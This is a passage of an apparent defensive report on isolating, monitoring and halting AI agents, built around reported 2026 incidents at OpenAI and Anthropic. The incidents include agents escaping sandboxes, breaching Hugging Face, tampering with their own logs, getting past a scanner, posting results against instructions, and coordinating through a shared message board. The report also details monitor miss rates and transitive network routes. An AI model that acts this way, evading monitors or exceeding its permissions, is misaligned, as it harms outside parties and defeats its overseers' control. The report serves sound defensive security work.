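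A saved page cannot take an order or process a form, so developers can build working replicas for tasks that need these functions. Huxiu points to WebArena, an independent research project that provides a shopping site, a forum and other sites with realistic data that researchers can run themselves. Replicas would have prevented some of the harm in Anthropic's October cases, since an invented homicide tip sent to a copy of a police website would not reach detectives. However, developers have to build each replica, and a model may behave differently if it can tell that the site is a copy.

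OpenAI's training environment is not completely offline. OpenAI says it still needs some outside connections to collect performance metrics, record logs and manage logins. An agent could get out indirectly through any of these services, and in a later test one did so through the metrics service.

### Anthropic's blocks on outbound traffic

In a security drive that began in April 2026, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so routes nobody has thought about stay closed and engineers have to request the ones they need. It also retired some shared internal services and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. These checks make it harder for an intruder to impersonate a service, but they don't stop a genuine service from relaying an agent's request.

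This work did not cover the outside firm's test environment in which Claude broke into real companies. Anthropic has since written rules for cyber evaluations that it follows internally and asks outside testers to accept if they use unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, the sandbox has no internet access and can connect only to the model's API. The API keys stay outside the sandbox, and the tester verifies the configuration before every evaluation. In October Anthropic also cut live web access for all its internal evaluations, as Southern reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

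A sandbox with one permitted connection is easy to check, because any other traffic indicates a mistake or an attempted escape. But the Cowork leak went through this kind of connection, so the tester also has to limit which API functions the sandbox can use. If the harness runs outside the sandbox and only sends code in, the sandbox may need no network connection.

Both companies now close their networks by default and approve a few connections. Their approaches differ roughly in line with what went wrong at each. OpenAI's agents moved through several internal systems, so the company has focused on layers and supporting services. Anthropic's worst cases began with a connection that two companies both believed was closed, so its rules focus on a simple boundary that someone checks every time. An organisation that has neither problem under control should probably start with Anthropic's approach,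 which is cheaper and catches the more basic mistake.

### The cost of closing routes

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could access the internet. It soon restored a limited path for running code, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could resume. On 18 August, a significant number of workloads involving its upcoming Astra model were still waiting to move to the new environment. Safety and alignment research had priority. OpenAI says meeting the new standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", though these came from stronger sandboxes as well as network changes.

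Closing network routes most hinders work that needs current information and tasks on live websites that nobody has copied. Cybersecurity tests may need tools that the agent would otherwise download during the test. A fixed package store also goes out of date, so until someone updates it, agents may install software with flaws that its makers have already repaired.

Closing a route can also break tasks that relied on it. The OpenAI agent that tried to get out through the package store on 8 May was working on a spreadsheet that linked to Google Drive files it could not open. Engineers who close a route should therefore find out which tasks used it, then either supply the missing material or withdraw those tasks. Otherwise the stricter network gives agents more reason to look for a way out.

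Some work will still need live access. OpenAI's technical report rules this out for high-risk workloads. Other research workloads may fetch live pages only through the controlled web service, with case-by-case approval and the same security controls. Anthropic and the tester jointly consider exceptions for outside evaluations of unreleased models, based on whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes beyond its declared scope. AISI's July exercise would probably have failed this demanding condition, because three days passed before an alert.

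A written exception should name the workload, the destinations, the functions allowed there, the person responsible and an end date. It should also lapse whenever the organisation changes the model. Such an expiry would have forced AISI to reconsider its agents' open internet access.

### One coding agent's connections

Few organisations train frontier models or need an offline copy of the web, but most could map an agent's network connections. Suppose a company runs a coding agent in a VM on its cloud account to fix bugs in an internal application. The firewall permits seven connections, none to the internet.

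| Permitted connection | Where it can lead | Transitive route outside? | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's API | The provider's file storage and web tools | Yes | Accept only this session's token, with uploads and web tools off |
| Package mirror | Public package registries | Yes | Serve only packages that staff have approved and copied in advance |
| Code repository | A build system that runs new code with internet access | Yes | Build the agent's changes without network access or secrets until a person has reviewed them |
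| DNS server | Outside name servers | Yes | Answer only for the internal names the agent needs |
| Log collector | An outside monitoring company | Yes | Accept log entries and offer no other function |
| Cloud control system | New machines, network routes and firewall rules | Yes | Block it |
| Test database | No further system | No | Give each agent its own copy |

Six of the seven lead outside. The code repository is probably the one most people would miss, because storing code seems harmless. Build systems often run a proposed change automatically to test it before anyone accepts it. Hugging Face's build system did this with the change that OpenAI's agents proposed in July, and the code sent a signal over the network.

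Even under the safer arrangements, the model provider still receives whatever the agent reads, the monitoring company receives the logs, and reviewed code may eventually run with internet access. But the agent can no longer choose who receives the data, and the organisation has already decided to trust both companies with it. The organisation also needs to redraw the map whenever one of these services gains a new connection of its own, because the agent's firewall rules will not show the change.

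## Monitoring agents and approving their actions

A map of an agent's connections shows what it could reach, but not what it did. To find that out, an organisation needs a record of the agent's actions and a monitor, which is a person, rule or model that checks those actions. Some monitors raise an alarm, and others can block an action before it happens.

### What to record

If the invoice agent pays £480 to the wrong supplier, the cause could be a forged invoice, a model error or an employee's instruction. An investigator can't tell which from a list of payments, and needs several kinds of record.

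| Record | What it can reveal about the payment |
|---|---|
| Instructions, including the harness's own | Whether somebody asked for it |
| Tool calls, with their exact contents | What the agent sent to the payment system, and when |
| Tool results | What the agent had read beforehand, such as an invoice with hidden instructions |
| Identity used | Which agent and credential made the payment, and for which user |
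| Network events | Whether the agent's environment contacted any other system |
| Host events, such as programs starting or gaining privileges | Whether code did something that doesn't appear among the tool calls |

The organisation should keep tool results in its logs, even though they are bulky. A call that follows a prompt injection looks authorised in the log, and without the results, which contain the injected text, an investigator may never learn why the agent made it. Results can also contain passwords and confidential documents, so the organisation should remove secrets and restrict who can read the rest.

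Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has been setting a common baseline for its research systems that covers identity, network and cloud control activity. It is also adding sensors to host machines and setting tripwires, which are decoys, such as a false credential, that no legitimate task should touch. A tripwire alert is unusually informative because it has few innocent explanations.

### Keeping the record intact and connected

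OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own records, but OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors receive. This suggests that the agents altered only the records they could reach, which is a good reason to keep a copy where agents cannot access it.

Software outside the sandbox should therefore write each entry and send it immediately to a separate add-only store, like Airlock's ledger. The credentials for that system also need separate storage, since the secrets that OpenAI's agents read on 19 July included some belonging to the monitoring tool. Records from independent sources help reveal errors and gaps. If the network gateway logs an upload that the harness did not, one record is wrong or incomplete, and somebody should investigate.

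An investigator can follow one agent across several systems if the harness assigns each task an identifier and attaches it to every tool call and subagent. The investigator can then search for that identifier in the payment system, the mailbox and the gateway. Some outside services don't store the identifier, so the investigator has to match their entries by time and credential. Matching works only if the systems' clocks agree and each agent has its own credential, which OpenAI's agents did not have for the package store.

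Investigators following one agent at a time would still have found the message board hard to recognise, because a note appears in each agent's log only as a file that the agent wrote or read. They also need to search by file, folder or account to find agents that have used the same one.

### What people catch when they approve actions

Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests, but this rate doesn't measure how often they approved requests they should have refused. If 93% of the requests were safe and users refused all the others, their supervision would have been perfect.

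Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer rate of 97% and describes an experiment that measures vigilance directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

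Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and an engineer whose live database was at risk might be more careful. Anthropic also published the study to justify making the reviewer the default. Still, the drop over a session fits the fatigue the company had already noticed among its users, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss.

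Many users turn off some or all approval requests. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. An organisation that relies on human approval should first check how many of its agents still request it.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans Claude submitted for approval, though they may have rejected many because they were unwanted rather than dangerous. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This is consistent with the experiment if such reviews are rare and the reviewer has time to do them properly. For the invoice agent, a person could approve the few payments each day that exceed £500, with the invoice and purchase order shown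 alongside. The request should show the payment exactly as the bank will receive it, because the agent's description may be wrong or misleading.

### What the sandbox and the automated reviewer achieve

Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%, so a user who once had 100 would now have 16. This figure measures interruptions rather than harm, so it excludes any damage the agent does to the project files it is allowed to change. Users may read 16 requests more carefully than 100, but the figure doesn't measure that either.

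The automated reviewer's 83% catch rate does measure harm, but from a small sample. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* bases this figure on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. The reviewer missed about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it excludes any that nobody noticed.

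Other tests gave different results. One used attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company that Anthropic had engaged to find weaknesses in the reviewer.

| Test | Share of dangerous actions the reviewer missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% |
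| Apollo Research's attacks, after Anthropic had strengthened the reviewer | 7% |

The real cases were probably the hardest because the danger often depended on what the user had agreed to. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised a dangerous action but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised it. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history.

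The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. This prevents the agent from persuading the reviewer to approve an action, and it keeps most injected text out of the reviewer's input. But the reviewer sometimes can't tell whether the agent looked up a detail, such as a job number, or made it up. The reviewer also doesn't check edits inside the project folder, which users can inspect and reverse later, so settings files there still need their own protection.

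The reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's employees, but false alarms can still outnumber real ones when harmful actions are rare. If a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and ten are harmful, the reviewer would block about eight harmful actions and 40 harmless ones, so five blocks in six would be mistakes. In Claude Code, a mistaken block usually leads to only one retry, because the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. If every block paged an engineer, the engineer would probably start ignoring the pages.

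Some evidence also comes from real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. A model graded the sessions. Users chose their own approval mode, so differences between them may explain part of the gap.

### Blocking an action or reviewing it afterwards

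A blocking monitor examines an action before the harness carries it out. It has to decide quickly, usually without knowing what the agent will do next, and every mistaken block interrupts legitimate work. A monitor that reviews actions afterwards can take longer and examine the whole session, but by then the agent may have sent an email or deleted a database.

Before the summer's incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since added a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also asks outside testers to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, using a monitor that has been given the scope of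 the exercise. Without it, the monitor might not be able to distinguish an attack on the practice target from one on a real company. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists real-time monitoring among the measures AISI completed before resuming most of its evaluations.

Later review is still necessary because blocking monitors miss things, but there is too much for people to read. Semafor, a news site, reported that the outside investigators at OpenAI had roughly 1,300 transcripts, many containing millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even at one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read them all. Models therefore have to do most of the reading, and people can check only what the models select.

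A review has to happen while the action can still be reversed. If the organisation holds the invoice agent's payments for four hours, a review within that time is as effective as a block. Messages to suppliers can't be reversed once sent, so the organisation has to check them before the agent sends them.

### Harm spread over a long task

Checking each action separately can miss a harmful sequence. Suppose the invoice agent reads one supplier's confidential prices, copies them into a summary for the finance team, and later attaches that summary to a query sent to a competing supplier. The agent is allowed to read prices, write summaries and send queries to approved suppliers, so each step looks acceptable. A monitor can detect the leak only if it has a record of where the summary's contents came from.

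OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this problem in a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model attempted a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

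OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but several other entrants had already copied the method. Fast review shortened the time the post was visible, but it did not undo the disclosure.

In another task, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions from the service that graded them. A scanner blocked its first attempt, so the model found a way past the scanner and wrote, in its reasoning and its comments to the user, that this was its purpose. The scanner examined only one piece of text at a time, but a monitor that read the whole session would have had the failed attempt, the stated purpose and the second attempt together.

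OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to remember instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that examines the entire session as it develops. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier tasks. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the model's misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be low-severity.

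That judgement deserves some caution. In one miss, the model issued a command to stop every process it could on the machine, but the command timed out before doing any damage. The replays were also inexact, since a model may act differently each time, and they covered only kinds of failure that OpenAI already knew about.

A monitor that follows one agent through a long task can also miss harm spread across several agents, as in the attack on Hugging Face. To catch this kind of cooperation, a monitor must compare sessions, particularly when the agents use the same service.

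### Whether a monitor would have caught the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI claims that its current reasoning monitor, which examines the model's available reasoning text as well as its actions, would have caught the early activity had it been running in July. OpenAI says the monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary tests, the automated reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

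OpenAI ran these tests when it already knew what the agents had done. The results are good evidence that the agents' reasoning and actions contained warning signs, but much weaker evidence that the monitor would catch an unfamiliar attack. A high catch rate on one incident also means little without the number of false alarms elsewhere. Somebody would also have had to act on the alert, and on 27 June the on-call staff let the run continue.

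The timing of a page also affects what it can prevent. A page on 9 July, for example, would have come a day too late to prevent the escape but two days before the agents first extracted credentials from Hugging Face's servers.

Limited coverage seems to have been the more basic failure. OpenAI had mainly monitored internal use of frontier models and frontier training runs, rather than every workload with tools. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. Fast detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more expensive systems. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

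By October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described four automated layers followed by a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current traffic. The audits are particularly useful because they can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to simulate.

Late in 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reported gaps in the monitoring OpenAI had in July, and *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) warned that models' reasoning is becoming less visible to monitors. Developers can make this loss of visibility worse by rewarding or penalising a model for what its reasoning text contains, which may teach it to hide its actual reasoning. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on reasoning text in a fraction of its runs. A monitor that examines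 only actions, like Claude Code's reviewer, still works when the reasoning is misleading, so it makes sense to use one alongside a monitor that reads the reasoning.

### What endpoint security tools cannot observe

Many companies run endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers. It records which programs start, what they change and where they connect, and it can usually stop a program or cut a computer off from the network. Security teams considering Claude Cowork asked why their EDR could not inspect the agent's activity.

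Cowork runs the agent's code in a VM, which appears to EDR software on the host as a single process. The VM's isolation protects the user's computer from the agent, but it also prevents the EDR software from monitoring the programs inside. A process sandbox usually hides much less because its programs run on the host's kernel, so a company that chooses a VM for its stronger isolation may lose visibility into what the agent does.

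Anthropic lets administrators export Cowork's event logs, but acknowledges that retrieving them afterwards is not live monitoring. Investigators can use the export to see what the agent did, but it doesn't restore the EDR software's ability to recognise and stop an attack in progress. If a company collects the logs every hour, nearly an hour may pass before anyone can begin to react. A log of the agent's tool calls may also omit what a program did after the agent started it.

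A company could install a sensor inside the VM, but an agent that took over the VM's kernel might be able to disable it. Monitoring the VM's network traffic and shared folders from outside provides less detail but is much harder for the agent to interfere with. Using both would provide most of the monitoring data the company needs. Some companies' rules also require EDR coverage of every system, so their security and compliance teams should decide how to treat the VM before employees start using it.

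### Monitoring behind hard limits

Monitoring is most useful for actions that the limits have to allow. For example, a monitor given the agent's task could have flagged the invented homicide tip as unrelated to it. Monitoring can also reveal a missing limit. An alert on any internet traffic from Anthropic's supposedly offline tests would have exposed the open connection months earlier.

Reviewing an agent's actions is a poor substitute for limiting what it can do, because an agent can try repeatedly. If a reviewer has an 83% chance of catching each harmful action, and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. Claude Code stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row. If the agent makes its attempts one after another, this lowers the chance to 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%, which is still far too high for an action that could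 destroy a company's records.

Owners can therefore decide whether to monitor or remove each permission by asking what would happen if the monitor missed one misuse. If the invoice agent sends a supplier an unnecessary query, the company can apologise, so monitoring is probably enough. If the agent could change every supplier's bank details, one miss might be very expensive, and the owner should remove that permission however good the monitor is.

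## Stopping an agent and recovering

A monitor's alert limits the damage only if a person or software then stops the agent. By that time the agent may have started subagents, scheduled jobs, created accounts and left code running on other machines. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* similarly notes that powerful AI systems in general run across many computers, so they can't be shut down from a single point.

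### Why ending one process is not a halt

OpenAI took ten days to get from stopping the ExploitGym runs, on 19 July, to shutting down the last known copy of the model. Early on 20 July, it ended six workloads that agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts they had set up, and disabled 311 sections of the package store they had used for messages. It then blocked ExploitGym from running, so nobody could restart it by accident. By 23 July, staff reported that every workload using that family of research models had stopped. On 29 July, they found another version of the model, with little traffic, and shut that down too.

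Some of what the agents had set up could also keep running after they were stopped. At Hugging Face, they had installed a script that checked for new commands every five seconds. Stopping the agents would have cut off the commands but left the script running on Hugging Face's servers. Inside OpenAI, agents had replaced a trusted software image in the package store with one of their own, and any later test that loaded it would have run their code. OpenAI found no evidence that any test did.

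A full halt and recovery therefore has seven parts, and only the first concerns the model itself.

| Step | What can go wrong without it | Check for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stop model output | The agent keeps making tool calls | The payment system logs no new requests |
| End subagents and scheduled jobs, and block restarts | A helper or a timed job carries on with the task | Nothing is running under the task's identifier |
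| Revoke credentials | A script or an outsider keeps using the access | The bank refuses every old credential |
| Cut network access | Code that is already running sends data out | A test connection fails |
| Preserve evidence | Investigators cannot work out what happened | A colleague can open a copy stored elsewhere |
| Find what the agent left behind | The problem returns after the restart | Staff have compared accounts, settings and outgoing messages with an earlier copy |
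| Undo or compensate for its actions | The harm remains after the agent has gone | Staff have cancelled or recovered each wrong payment |

The first four steps should take minutes, and different people can do them at the same time. Preserving evidence can slow the response. Deleting a virtual machine stops the code inside it but also destroys the record of what was running, so it is usually better to disconnect, freeze and copy the machine. When OpenAI took the package store offline on 5 July, it kept the store's data. If copying would let the agent do more damage, responders should stop the agent first and accept some loss of evidence.

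Responders have to revoke all of an agent's credentials, including any it obtained or created for itself. On 9 July, OpenAI's agents got the package store to issue them access tokens valid for a year. An agent that has copied a signing key can make new tokens after responders cancel the old ones, as happened at OpenAI on 19 July, so responders also need to replace the key.

Staff can reverse some actions exactly, by restoring a file or cancelling a payment before the bank releases it. For other actions, they can only compensate, by asking for money back, correcting a false message or changing a leaked password. They also need to tell the people affected. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that in June an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but that the authorities only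 heard about it in September. OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to individual patient records, but the portal's operators lost three months in which they could have checked for themselves.

### The timing condition

A halt prevents serious harm only if it finishes first:

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time to serious harm

All of these times are measured from the agent's first harmful action. At Hugging Face, agents went from one compromised server process to administrator-level access in under 13 hours, so preventing that would have required completing all three stages in less time.

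Hugging Face stopped the attack two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*. Two days is far too long even if detection was immediate. OpenAI received its own alert eight days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and responders began stopping runs 5 hours 34 minutes later. With the same delay between alert and response, OpenAI would have needed to detect the intrusion within about 7 hours 26 minutes of the first command, with no time left to complete the stop.

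The 13-hour limit is also generous, because the agents had extracted credentials from Hugging Face's servers before they ran any commands there, and a leaked credential is already serious. A company should set its limit so that it can stop an agent before the earliest harm it can't reverse. An agent that sends email may cause such harm within seconds, before any person can respond. The company then has to block the action or delay it, as the four-hour hold delays the invoice agent's payments.

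Detection is the least certain stage because it may never happen, and a faster halt makes no difference if the monitor never raises an alert. Axios reports that in Anthropic's tests of its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6, the monitoring missed half of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. Anthropic had designed the attacks for the test, so the results don't give a detection rate for ordinary misbehaviour.

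The condition also has to hold at the worst time of the week. Agents work through weekends, and OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July, 19 July and 20 September all fell on a Saturday or Sunday. An average response time measured during office hours can therefore be badly misleading.

### The incident of 20 September

By September OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks, rebuilt much of its network and expanded its monitoring. On 20 September, an internal research model was working on an information-search task in a sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI, the model had used its built-in search tool and had tried and failed to reach a search engine directly. It then found a gap in the DNS filtering that let it send queries to a public chatbot. The access was limited, and OpenAI considered the incident less severe than the earlier ones.

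The monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown that should have followed did not happen. TechSpot reports that the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, for a total of roughly 2 hours 48 minutes.

The shutdown failed, and staff probably should have paused the run themselves. Since August, OpenAI had expected them to pause any run if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. Unauthorised internet access presumably warrants such an alert, in which case they missed the deadline by about two hours. The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the software had already stopped the run. An acknowledgement shows only that somebody has received an alert, so responders also need to confirm that the agent has stopped, preferably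 from a log that the halt system doesn't write.

OpenAI blocked the gap at two independent layers and stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Before resuming, the company wanted to validate the fix and have testers attack the system again. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The escape was the first OpenAI had reported since announcing its stronger controls on 18 August (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*).

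OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run with further alignment measures. The old run had already penalised this kind of escape, so restarting it with the same penalty would have been hard to justify. OpenAI stopped its research for 11 days but kept ChatGPT and the public API running. Not having to cut off customers must have made the decision to stop easier.

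The full extent of that weekend's activity is uncertain. Kahn also reports that the research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. If so, stopping the one run that raised an alert would not have stopped all of the activity.

### The 30-minute and 35-second standards

OpenAI has published several time limits for its response, and they have different starting points.

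| Standard | When the clock starts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Staff receive a notice within 30 minutes | When the monitoring surfaces concerning activity | Goal |
| Staff pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false | When the page reaches them | In operation since August, but depends on people |
| Model output stops within 35 seconds | When the halt system receives an order | In operation for frontier research |
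| A job stops automatically if monitoring detects internet access | At detection | In operation by November |
| An evaluation ends if nobody answers a page | After a short wait | In development in August |
| Output stops instantly | When the halt system receives an order | Goal |

The 35-second limit comes from a central system that, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*, is connected to every research workload that runs a model. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it works. A monitor sends the system the identifier of a job that has to stop. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. To save time, that software stores recent permissions temporarily, so an old approval can remain valid for up to 35 seconds.

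This design has an advantage over sending a stop command to the agent's own machine because the agent can't continue without the model, and it can't get the model's output by ignoring a command or restarting its harness. Control Room also fails closed: if it breaks, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, all jobs that depend on Control Room lose access to the model until the service returns. This rule covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research.

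日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes an automatic stop on internet access, which addresses the situation that went wrong in September. No human has to decide whether to stop the agent in a case that has few innocent explanations. Axios quotes a broader aim of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

The 30-minute notice, 30-minute decision and 35-second stop together take just over an hour. On the Hugging Face timetable, that would leave monitoring almost 12 hours to detect the intrusion. The events of September show that a published limit may not hold in practice. The 35-second stop also applies only to the model's output, so a program the agent has already started may keep running. An agent that makes a tool call every five seconds could make seven more calls before the stop takes effect.

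### False alarms and essential services

Companies with ordinary agents can buy parts of such a system. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and also blocks the agent's credentials. OpenAI offers customers monitoring that can stop a conversation, but its developer guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, warns that the monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate work. Whether the monitoring can stop an agent automatically depends on how the customer's software calls the model, so customers should test this before relying on it.

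Pausing the agent is usually the right response to an uncertain alert because staff can reverse it. Suppose pausing the invoice agent for an hour costs £200 in staff time, while an hour of misuse could cost £10,000 at the agent's payment limits. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance that the alert is real exceeds £200 ÷ £10,000, or 2%. If five out of six alerts are false, the chance is still about 17%. This calculation leaves out the alert fatigue that frequent false alarms cause.

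Stopping an agent that people depend on, such as one that schedules ambulances, could do more harm than most of its errors. An abrupt stop can also leave a job half done, with only some of a database's records moved or only some of a firewall's rules in place. The harness should therefore divide long jobs into steps that staff can finish or reverse without the agent.

An essential service needs a fallback mode that keeps its most important functions running after a halt. From least to most disruptive, the agent might prepare drafts for people to approve, a simple program with fixed rules might take over, or staff might do the work by hand. Drafts are suitable only if the company still trusts the agent's output and has removed the agent's ability to act. After a suspected compromise, the fallback shouldn't use the agent's credentials, memory or connectors, or the same problem may affect the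 fallback too.

The fallback also needs enough staff. Suppose the invoice agent handles 300 invoices a day and is replaced by two clerks who take six minutes per invoice. In an eight-hour day they can process 160, so the backlog grows by 140 a day. The company can manage this for a while by paying the most urgent invoices first. A hospital can't handle a backlog of ambulance calls that way, so it would need trained dispatchers on duty before it let an agent run the service.

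### Restoring service

OpenAI's first recovery in July was too quick, and agents were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

The second recovery was much more thorough. OpenAI reinstalled the machines it knew agents had compromised and began to rebuild the whole cluster, its database and its storage. It moved the research models to restricted storage and approved workloads one by one. ExploitGym stayed off, and even lower-risk cyber tests needed new approval.

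A sensible order is to rebuild affected systems from pre-incident copies and replace their keys, then restore the logs, monitoring and halt system and test them while no agent is running. The network restrictions come next, then new credentials. The agent should return last, initially with read-only access and with any memory emptied or restored from an earlier version. Restoring it before its monitoring would reduce supervision at the point when the repairs have had the least testing.

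Someone also has to decide when the evidence is good enough to restore the agent. OpenAI's plan after the July incident includes specifying who may approve restoration. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the September pause, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. An ordinary company needs much less paperwork, but should at least record what failed, what has changed and which test shows that the change works.

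### A halt drill for the invoice agent

The company can rehearse all this on a copy of the invoice agent, with invented suppliers and a simulated bank that holds payments for four hours. The drill should start on a Sunday evening, with no warning to the staff on call. Beforehand, the organiser turns off the automatic stop, starts a helper agent, creates a second access token and schedules an email to a supplier for 1 hour 45 minutes into the drill.

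| Time from start | What happens | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The organiser makes the agent queue three payments to an unapproved supplier | The monitor raises an alert by 0:15 |
| 0:15 | The alert pages the person on call | Someone with authority to stop the agent answers by 0:20 |
| 0:20 | The responder investigates | The responder orders a stop by 0:50 |
| 0:50 | The automatic stop fails | The responder notices and stops the agent by hand, and the payment system logs no new request after 0:55 |
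| 0:55 | Staff end other jobs, revoke credentials and cut network access | By 1:10 the helper has stopped, the bank refuses both tokens and a test connection fails |
| 1:10 | Staff preserve the evidence | By 1:30 a colleague can open a separate copy of the instructions, tool results and payment log |
| 1:30 | Staff search for anything left behind | They find and cancel the scheduled email before 1:45 |
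| 1:45 | Staff reverse the agent's actions | They cancel all three payments by 2:30, before the bank can release them at 4:00 |
| 2:30 | A clerk takes over urgent work | The clerk pays one genuine test invoice by 3:30 without using the agent |
| Next working day | Staff restore the agent | Monitoring and the halt system pass a test first, and the agent returns with read-only access |

The company fails the drill if any false payment leaves the bank, the email goes out or an old credential still works, however quickly staff complete the other steps. If staff miss any other pass mark, they should fix the cause and repeat the drill within a month. In the next drill, the organiser should switch off the halt system itself and make the agent request another payment. The company passes if the model stops producing output within one minute and the payment never reaches the bank.

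## What an organisation must be able to do

The halt drill for the invoice agent works only if someone answers a page on a Sunday evening, has permission to stop the agent and knows which credentials to revoke. Other controls also depend on people, who must review allowlists to keep them short and patch sandboxes to keep them secure. To keep its technical controls working, an organisation needs an owner for every agent, authority to stop work, a joint response by security and AI staff, prompt patching, regular review of exceptions, control over suppliers, and time and money for repairs.

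### Owners and the authority to stop

An agent's owner is responsible for its job, its permissions and its retirement. Many agents seem to have no owner. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that publishes security guidance, only 15% of respondents said more than three-quarters of their agents had an owner (*More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations*, 2026). Another alliance survey, reported in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, found that responsibility for agents' logins and access was fragmented.

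Companies pay more attention to deploying agents than to retiring them. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 59% of respondents clearly documented what their agents were for and 68% reviewed permissions, but only 21% had a formal process for retiring an agent. An agent that nobody retires keeps its credentials. If the invoice agent's owner leaves, the company should name a new owner that day or suspend the agent.

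Before an incident happens, an organisation must give someone the authority to stop an agent, as an article in Corporate Compliance Insights argues. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* cites the case of Knight Capital, a trading firm that accidentally reactivated a dormant program in 2012. The program made millions of mistaken trades, and the firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes. At that rate, spending ten minutes finding someone with the authority to stop it would have cost almost $100 million. The program wasn't an AI agent, but an agent with access to payments could also lose money too quickly for managers to meet and decide what to do.

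Sumeet Chabria, a consultant whom American Banker interviewed, says a bank needs to settle who has authority, what triggers a stop, what the fallback is, and who tells the regulator and the customer. More people should be able to stop an agent than to restart it, because a mistaken stop usually costs less than a mistaken restart. For the invoice agent, the company might write:

| Decision | Who may take it |
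|---|---|
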